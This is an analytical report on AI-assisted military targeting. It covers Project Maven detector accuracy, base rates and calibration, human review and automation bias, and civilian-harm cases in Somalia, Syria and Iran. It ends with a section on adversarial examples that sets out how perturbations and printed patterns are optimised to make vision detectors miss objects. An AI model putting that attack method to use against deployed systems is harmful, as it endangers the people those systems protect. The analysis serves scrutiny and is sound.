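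Manufacturers responded by putting a small computer and a vision model on the drone. While the link works, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores the appearance of the marked area, finds the best match in each new frame and steers to keep that match in the centre of the picture. If the link then fails, the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone. Like any tracker, the software can switch to the wrong object, and the pilot cannot correct it once the link is lost.

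Reports suggest that AI guidance makes drones much more likely to hit their targets. In 2024 Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 percent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 percent. He predicted about 80 percent with AI guidance. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 or 80. Makarchuk's figure was a forecast from an official whose job was to promote the technology, and a fair test of either claim would require flying guided and unguided drones against the same jamming. A high hit rate also shows only that drones reach what their pilots marked, even if that was a decoy or an ambulance.

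Some drone designs use an object detector to find a target by its class, without a pilot marking it. Nobody reviews a mistaken detection on such a drone before the strike, whereas an analyst and a commander would review one on an MSS screen.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. Certain guided missiles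 are semi-autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A drone that follows the vehicle its pilot marked appears to be semi-autonomous too, but one that picks its own vehicle is not.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander can meet the requirement by assessing an area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates autonomously. No human has to be in the loop for each attack, and US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

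Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that no programme was known to have gone through this review when the Pentagon updated its policy in 2023. The updated policy let the deputy defence secretary waive most of the review for urgent military need. A later U.S. law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration.

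These rules come from the directive's 2023 edition. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new text shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

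MSS does not fit these definitions well. It fires nothing itself, and a person approves every target, so the rules for autonomous weapons do not cover it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike should itself count as a weapon system. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne during its early support for Ukraine, said yes when Manson asked whether Maven was a weapons system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions. The argument matters because a click on "accept" can be enough for a detection to count as a target selected by a human, however little thought went into the click.

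### Whether a fast review is a real one

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an aid that was usually right. When it failed to flag an event, they responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When it gave wrong advice, they followed it in about 65 percent of cases, although the gauges showed the correct information. Members of the same group found similar errors among professional airline pilots, so expertise alone does not prevent them.

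In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. These results support training operators on how the models fail, although an online task with no lives at stake differs greatly from work in a targeting cell.

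Improving a detector can make its remaining errors harder for analysts to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. An analyst checking hundreds of detections for a rare error has much the same task.

There are signs of this problem in Maven's history. One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." On its own, this is weak evidence, since a careful analyst would also accept a long run of correct boxes. But according to GZERO Media, Manson found more broadly that the pace is eroding people's ability to verify and cross-check. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio,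 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). There is some contrary evidence, since Probasco reports that soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed when changing weather made an algorithm perform worse.

In a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon says that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. This may be how US forces work in practice, but the Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring less. Moore said more specifically in 2024 that a human checks every step involving AI and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off." Analysts probably do catch obvious mistakes, but the greater danger is that they make the same mistake as the detector, such as taking a shed for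 a truck.

The value of a human check depends on the share of wrong boxes it catches. Suppose a detector returns 1,000 boxes, of which 200 are wrong, and analysts approve all the correct ones. If they catch 90 percent of the errors, 20 of the 820 boxes they approve are wrong, or about 2 percent. If they catch only 40 percent, 120 of the 920 boxes they approve are wrong, or 13 percent.

Analysts may also get worse at catching errors if they rarely identify vehicles unaided. A draft defence bill in the Senate would order the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A targeting cell could easily measure how many errors its analysts catch by adding known false boxes to their queue, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners.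 Running this test at 30 and then 80 targets an hour would show how many more errors get through at the higher speed.

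## Accuracy when no one is trying to deceive the model

The more often the detector is wrong, the more errors a human check has to catch, but there is little public evidence of how often that happens. Most of the figures come from officers' speeches and journalists' interviews, without a published test report. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years. In radar research, Zhou and colleagues expect an accurate system to have both a high detection rate and few false alarms. Each Maven figure is a single percentage, and it is usually unclear whether it measures detections or false alarms.

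### What the published figures measured

The earliest figures date from December 2017, when Maven's software processed video from ScanEagle, a small drone, at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (Government Executive, 2017) reports that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after just over a week, when the team had updated the algorithm six times. Shanahan, Maven's director, explained that the site could have more scrub or fewer buildings than the training videos, or animals that they had not shown. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from adjusting to that one site, and accuracy may have been lower at the next one.

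Other accounts of Maven's early years describe worse performance. More than half of its early detections in Somalia were wrong, according to Kraus's review of Katrina Manson's book. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, mentions algorithms that labelled clouds as flying school buses and, a year later in Afghanistan, trees as people. These accounts may be compatible with the ScanEagle figures. If the evaluators counted only how many of the real objects in view were labelled correctly, false detections on clouds would not have lowered the score.

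In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the 18th Airborne Corps described an Army test in which AI alone scored 44 percent, analysts alone about 85 percent, and analysts using the AI's cues about where to look more than 95 percent. The work took about one hour instead of more than five. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* calls these figures "precision", but O'Callaghan described the ability "to identify what to look for", which sounds more like recall.

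Precision is the more plausible reading. O'Callaghan said that an analyst no longer searches 700 square kilometres of imagery but rapidly checks what the computer has marked. If the software had found only 44 percent of the targets and the analysts had checked only its boxes, the team could not have found more than 44 percent. If the figures are precision, they are consistent. Out of 100 boxes, 44 would be right and 56 wrong, and analysts who kept all the right ones would have to reject at least 54 of the wrong ones to finish above 95 percent. The figures don't show how many targets the software never marked.

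The best-known comparison comes from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and the 18th Airborne's analysts 84 percent, according to a summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Air Force Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, and attributes the numbers to Pentagon data. Neither account gives the date of the test or the types of objects and images used. The analysts' score is almost the same as in 2021, so the tests may have been similar, in which case the software improved from 44 to 60 percent. But the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

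Even the Maven team found it hard to say whether its algorithms were better than people. Manson told The Wire China that the team had no human baseline, and that its members thought the comparison unfair because software could search far more territory than any person. According to an article from the Modern War Institute (2026), algorithms can work at a larger scale than people but are not necessarily more accurate. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, and Maven's software later detected the man in the same video in less than a second. This shows how a detector with mediocre average scores could prevent a death, but it is a single case, and it is unclear how many false detections the software made at the same setting.

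### What is known about 2025 and 2026

Developers have retrained or replaced the models many times since these percentages were measured, in 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what MSS shows its users today. The press still relies on them. In March 2026, for example, Air Force Times gave the 60 percent figure in the present tense.

Neither the NGA nor the Pentagon appears to have published a newer precision or recall figure for Maven. The NGA says Maven's successes include improving its models to "meet or exceed human" performance, but gives no number. When The Cipher Brief asked about the agency's progress with AI, Whitworth acknowledged that everyone wants "a report card" and cited the cut in latency. According to MeriTalk, the agency has accredited two models under formal criteria, one of them from Maven. Accreditation suggests someone has measured the models' accuracy,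 but outsiders can't judge the result without the scores.

People who know the field disagree about how good the models are. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, calls computer vision mature and blames institutions for adopting it slowly. Pierson also argues that analysts treat software as advisory even when it outperforms them. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, describes AI as "a narrow, faulty tool" whose limits the US military is still discovering. Cukor deliberately sent barely tested systems into real wars, arguing that only use in battle would make them reliable.

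Part of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different tasks. Pierson writes mainly about detecting changes and tracking known objects across wide areas, with an analyst to interpret the results. For that work, knowing that an object is a tank is often enough. Targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two related Russian tanks, and Pierson acknowledges that labelled images for such fine distinctions are hard to obtain.

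Recognition on board a weapon is harder still. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that target recognition on the autonomous drones she investigated "has not been successful". Their developers had a huge collection of images of Chinese ships, and in 2025 they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that a model could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. That is a manufacturer's estimate for a different system, so it doesn't measure Maven's current accuracy.

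### Why accuracy falls in a new place

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the images a detector was trained on and the images it processes in use. The visual patterns the detector relies on can be missing from the new images, or can appear on the wrong objects. The causes are ordinary, and several often occur together.

A change in terrain is the simplest reason a model's accuracy can fall. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, according to *Point, click, destroy*. People in Afghanistan stood out against dusty yellow ground, while those in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle. Manson told The Wire China that the objects were also different, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

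Weather and season change how the same place looks. Snow covers a vehicle's colour and blurs its outline, a low winter sun lengthens its shadow, and summer leaves hide parts of it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms failed to recognise objects in the snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

A new sensor or viewing angle can reduce accuracy just as much. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recognition program that had learned from one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Simpson, who is quoted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90%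 Success Rate*. A missile's length and fins may be easy to see from the side but shrink to a few pixels or blend into the launcher when seen from above. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which mattered most.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, attributes such failures to training data that has too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. The usual remedy is to collect more images, but militaries may have plenty from one angle and very few from any other, according to the same article. Makers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians from every side, but nobody outside Russia can easily photograph a Russian missile that way. On a drone boat with one camera, a drop of ocean spray on the lens can also be enough to disrupt tracking.

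Models can also fail when equipment changes. In Ukraine the algorithms could not tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, so they were useless for assessing damage after a strike. If a wreck is still labelled a tank, forces may fire a second missile at it. Pierson warns that models trained on a fixed dataset can quickly become obsolete as an enemy modifies its vehicles.

Retraining helped in Ukraine. US staff gathered satellite images of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had companies retrain their algorithms on them, sometimes overnight. The team also narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen. Scores began to recover, though Manson gives no final figure. The recovery took time and depended on a conspicuous enemy column that satellites could photograph. In the first days of a war, when MSS is supposed to save the most time, the detector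 may still be trained on images taken a year earlier in another country.

Frequent retraining makes the accuracy figures harder to use, because earlier tests did not cover the updated model. A US Department of Defense guide to testing AI systems (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the factors that make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

### When targets are rare

A detector can perform as well in the field as it did in testing, and most of its flags can still be wrong. In an invented example, 50 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are rocket launchers. A model correctly flags 90 percent of the launchers (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so only 31 percent of its roughly 145 flags are correct.

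The general rule is

precision = (recall × share of targets) ÷ (recall × share of targets + false-alarm rate × share of non-targets)

Here the precision is 0.0045 ÷ (0.0045 + 0.00995) ≈ 0.31. The share of vehicles that are targets, called the base rate, is often higher in test sets than in real use. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same model would flag 4,500 launchers and 50 other vehicles, for a precision of 99 percent.

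Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the model classifies correctly, is even more misleading. The model in the example gets 99 percent of the 10,000 vehicles right, but a model that never flags anything would get 99.5 percent right while finding no launchers.

Moving the threshold changes the mixture of errors. Suppose that a lower threshold raises recall to 98 percent and the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, while a higher one cuts them to 60 percent and 0.1 percent:

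| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 1 | 498 | 9% |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | 100 | 31% |
| High | 30 | 20 | 10 | 75% |

A unit defending a city against rockets might choose the low threshold and assign more analysts to check the flags. Using the middle threshold for strikes near civilians would be reckless without strong evidence from other sources, and even at the high threshold, a quarter of the flags are wrong. Changing the threshold doesn't make the model better at telling launchers from trucks. To reach 90 percent precision while still finding 45 launchers, the model would need a false-alarm rate of about one vehicle in 2,000.

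Narrowing the search also helps. If other intelligence points to a group of 500 vehicles that includes 40 of the launchers, the middle setting flags 36 launchers and about 5 other vehicles, and precision rises to almost 90 percent. But nobody then looks for the ten launchers elsewhere. The gain in precision is a good reason to combine a detector with other intelligence, provided the intelligence is right.

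According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it was deployed in Ukraine. At the resolution of xView's satellite images, that is about one false box for every 12 tiles, which might look acceptable to someone testing tiles one by one. Across the 700 square kilometres that O'Callaghan mentioned, it would come to 7,000 false boxes, and an analyst who spent five seconds on each would need almost ten hours to reject them all.

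### What a confidence score means

Users can safely rely on high confidence scores to decide which detections to trust only if the model is calibrated, which means that its scores match how often it is right. Testers check this by running the model on labelled images it has not seen, grouping the detections by score, and comparing each group's scores with the share of its detections that are right.

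Neural networks often fail this check. Training keeps reducing the loss by pushing scores on the training images towards 0 or 1, even after the model classifies those images correctly. The resulting scores can be too extreme for new images. Engineers can correct this by shrinking the model's raw outputs by a fixed factor, which they choose using labelled images held back from training. The ranking of the detections stays the same, so the correction makes the scores easier to interpret without removing any errors.

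Confidence scores can be badly wrong. Simpson's missile program was right about 25 percent of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", which worried Simpson more than the low accuracy. If its scores averaged about 0.9, a user would have expected about 10 errors in every 100 detections but gotten about 75. Raising the threshold gives little protection here, since many of the wrong detections also have high scores. The program might even have passed a calibration check on the oblique views it had learned from, because calibration on one kind of image does not guarantee calibration on another.

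A change in the base rate can spoil calibration even when every vehicle looks the same as in the test. Suppose testers calibrate a model on a set of vehicles, half of which are launchers, so that a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In the region with 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, the odds before looking at the image are 1 to 199 instead of even. The same score then corresponds to odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4 percent. Software could adjust the score automatically if someone supplied a reasonable estimate of how common launchers are. Without that adjustment, operators have to know to discount the score themselves, and Pierson reports that doctrine for handling confidence scores in operations is limited.

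## Evidence on civilian harm

No public evidence shows whether image recognition has made US strikes more or less harmful to civilians. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, so outsiders have only one before-and-after comparison, from Somalia, and a few individual cases.

Better detection may affect civilian harm differently in a single strike than over a whole campaign. If it halved the average number of civilian deaths per strike but the military then carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

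### The argument that better detection spares civilians

A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical to both deterrence, the avoidance of wars, and the protection of civilians", according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The spokesperson added that US forces could now win wars in a "responsible, precise, and technologically-dominant manner", but the quoted statement contains no figures.

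Computer vision could plausibly reduce civilian harm. A detector can spot a bystander before an analyst does, as Maven's software did with a shepherd in a drone video. More accurate identification should reduce strikes on the wrong vehicle, and faster searching could leave staff more time to check each target. But civilians benefit only if someone uses the information or the time to hold back a strike.

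The same ability also finds targets that people would have missed, and some of those may be civilians. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, said that militaries now use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A system meant to protect civilians would probably need different settings, with a low threshold for detecting people near a target, because missing one could be fatal and a false alarm would only cause a delay.

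### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. Shabibi used Airwars records to compare US strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after. The Intercept published the joint investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, and the last is derived from them.

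| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate accounts for the other 19.

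The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. The shares in the table correspond to roughly 9 harmful strikes out of 64 before Maven and 31 out of 153 after. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

The counts are also uncertain. Airwars gathers local reports of deaths and grades their reliability. Its *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting "fair". The minimums in the Somalia study add up to 104 deaths in four years, which is more than the lower figure of 91 for the whole campaign. The study therefore probably included weaker reports, unless Airwars has since revised its records. Weaker reports can still be true, but if monitors and journalists paid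 more attention to Somalia after 2017, the count would have risen even without any change in the strikes.

US Africa Command's own figures are a poor check on civilian harm. After a strike near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018, the command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). The Intercept (2020) found that the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded, yet the command acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year.

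### Looser rules and more strikes

The main rival explanation is a change in US policy. In a March 2017 directive, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities" for at least 180 days, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Both changes would be expected to increase the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians, and the table shows both increases.

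Trump signed the directive about nine months before Maven arrived, so the study's "before" period mixes strikes under the strict rules with strikes under the loose ones. Splitting that period at March 2017 would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of Maven. If the share of harmful strikes had already risen by December, the looser rules would be the more likely cause. If it rose only afterwards, there would be more reason to suspect Maven. The two-year totals can't show when the share rose.

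The number of strikes seems to depend more on who is president than on the software. Barack Obama's administration launched 48 in eight years, and Trump's launched 63 in 2019 alone. Joe Biden's launched only 51 in four years, according to a count by Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com quoted in Common Dreams, even though Maven was well established in the US military by then.

It is unclear how often troops in Somalia used Maven, since the first operators there disconnected it for a time. It could not have caused or prevented deaths in strikes carried out while it was off. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. If weak oversight made Somalia a convenient place to try new software, it may also have made strikes there more dangerous, with or without Maven.

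Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The finding that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is fair. But a reduction could easily have gone unseen in the same data, since Maven might have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more.

### The vehicle at Barisha

One case links a Maven detection to an attack much more directly. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat home after work at an olive press. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack,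 according to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book.

The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that it blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle and people wrongly treated it as a threat. The three men might well have driven past unnoticed if the detector had been worse. If the military's view is right, the same detection may have protected the soldiers at the compound. Public sources do not show what else the commander knew about the vehicle, or how much time passed between the detection and the attack. The evidence of Maven's role appears to come only from Manson's book, and the incident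 register in Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* classes it as press reporting only.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab with at least one Tomahawk missile. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts range from about 150 to 175.

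Within two weeks, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described a Pentagon finding that a US "targeting error" had led to the strike on the Iranian school. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reported that the preliminary findings pointed to outdated targeting data. Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* reported that a Defense Intelligence Agency database still classified the building as a military facility, although a wall had separated it from the neighbouring naval base for about ten years.

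The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators blamed the bombing of the school on a missed note and systems that did not exchange data. *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a forum repost of RT's summary of Bloomberg reporting, gives a more detailed, third-hand account. It reports that an American analyst recognised in 2019 that the site was an elementary school, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official database that planners use for strikes.

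Recent satellite pictures also showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old information and did not compare old and new pictures had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

Later reporting attributed a larger role to AI. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them because AI was only one of the four causes.

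The school building was already on record as a military site, so "overreliance on AI" does not mean that an object detector picked it out. MSS may have carried the old record into the strike plan, or staff may have assumed that the software had checked it. Some early commentary focused on Claude, the Anthropic language model inside MSS, but Defense One (2026) considers this a misunderstanding of Claude's role. There is no public evidence that Claude proposed the school as a target.

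Planners probably used MSS for this strike, but that also proves little about what caused the mistake. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Nearly every mistaken strike would therefore have involved it, whatever the cause.

The official account is still incomplete. In July, military leaders had not yet ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe the same week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

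That response is reasonable in principle. Minab offers some support for the protective argument, because software that compares old and new images could have flagged the wall and the entrance. But the analyst's correct finding never reached the planners, and a correct warning from software could get lost the same way.

### Three kinds of error

Accuracy tests measure wrong detections, such as labeling a tree as a person. Better models would directly reduce these errors. No public investigation appears to have traced a civilian death to a false Maven detection, but this is only mildly reassuring because the records that could reveal such a case are secret.

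A detector can also correctly identify an object that is civilian. Barakat's vehicle was one example, if his account is true. Another comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where Russian drones attacked without operator control on 6 July 2026. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that developers had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, and that the drones had identified some near a petrol station. A petrol station's canisters are normally civilian property, so a more accurate detector would only have found more of them. The three deaths in the attack resulted from a separate fault, in which one drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter.

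People can also make the wrong judgement with or without a detector, as they did at Minab when they trusted an old record. Such errors predate Maven. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier strikes in Afghanistan: a 2015 US strike on a medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike on misidentified individuals, which killed ten civilians. Better detection can help prevent such errors only if it gives people a reason to doubt what they believe and they have time to act on that doubt.

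### Records that could settle the question

The most useful record would be a log for each strike that shows whether a model first detected the target and, if so, the model version and confidence score. It should also show who accepted the detection, how long they took and what other evidence they had. Investigators could then match the log with the strike video and a serious assessment of civilian harm, including interviews with survivors.

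Researchers would also need records of cancelled strikes. If an operator cancels an attack because the software spots a child, the casualty count doesn't record it. Without such records, any study will miss much of the software's protective effect, if there is one.

The Pentagon already has to report civilian harm to Congress, and in its latest report it accepts that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Adding the role of AI to each entry would be a modest change. But Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and had carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). Hudson points out that no rule requires a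 pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

With these records, researchers could compare strikes that began with a detection to strikes that did not, under the same rules and against similar targets. To reliably detect a fall in the share of harmful strikes from 20 to 10 percent, they would need about 200 strikes in each group. That is nearly twice as many as the Somalia study had in total. The war with Iran involved far more strikes, but MSS supported almost all of them, so the useful comparison there would be between targets that computer vision found and those that planners took from older lists.

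## Printed patterns that hide objects from cameras

The missed objects and false detections described so far were accidents, but an enemy can also try to cause such errors on purpose. For example, an enemy could try to keep a rocket launcher off the MSS map by covering it with a printed pattern that makes a detector miss the launcher.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the standard definition for a classifier f, a model that assigns the label f(x) to an image x. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if

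f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the set of changes to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ is their overall size, and ε is the largest size allowed. Without a limit, an attacker could turn a picture of a tank into a picture of a cow, and the model would be right to change its answer. Within the limit, the attacker looks for the change that maximises the model's error:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

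where y is the correct label. This is training in reverse. A training program keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. A common method works out for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, moves all of them slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats.

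Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. A very simple model might compute its score as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the same small changes are in random directions, they mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary noise but fail when someone chooses the changes to lower its score.

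### Why trained networks have this weakness

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks give weight to patterns people cannot see because those patterns help them classify images. Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly until a network mistook each one for another class, then gave it that class as its label. A dog that the network mistook for a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". To a person, the collection looked mislabelled, yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that are associated with cats in ordinary photographs too. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because they predict the label but a small change to the image can reverse them. Training reinforces anything that lowers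 the loss, so a network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails.

A newer explanation is based on superposition, the way networks usually represent more features than they have dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using only 512 numbers. The features have to overlap, so changing one also changes others a little, and an attacker can combine many of these small changes. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small artificial networks, where they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. A search program found attacks nearly identical to the calculated ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main reason such attacks work, though they acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus.

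The two accounts are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that a network trained on attacked images drops its non-robust features and so has fewer features to pack together. But neither account covers every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from attacks that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

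The cause matters in practice because an enemy may not have the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole target model, including its weights, and can calculate the attack directly. A transfer attacker builds the attack on a similar model and hopes it also works on the target. If the attack relies on features that most networks learn from similar data, it has a fair chance of working on a model the attacker has never seen, but an attack on a blind spot probably won't transfer. In the artificial networks, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5 to 98 percent as the networks' features became more alike.

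### From altered files to printed patches

An attacker who wants to make invisible changes to an image has to access the file after the camera has recorded it. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* points out that someone who has broken into a military network could do far more damage in other ways. Altering the files makes more sense when images are sent between two organisations, for example from a satellite company to its customer.

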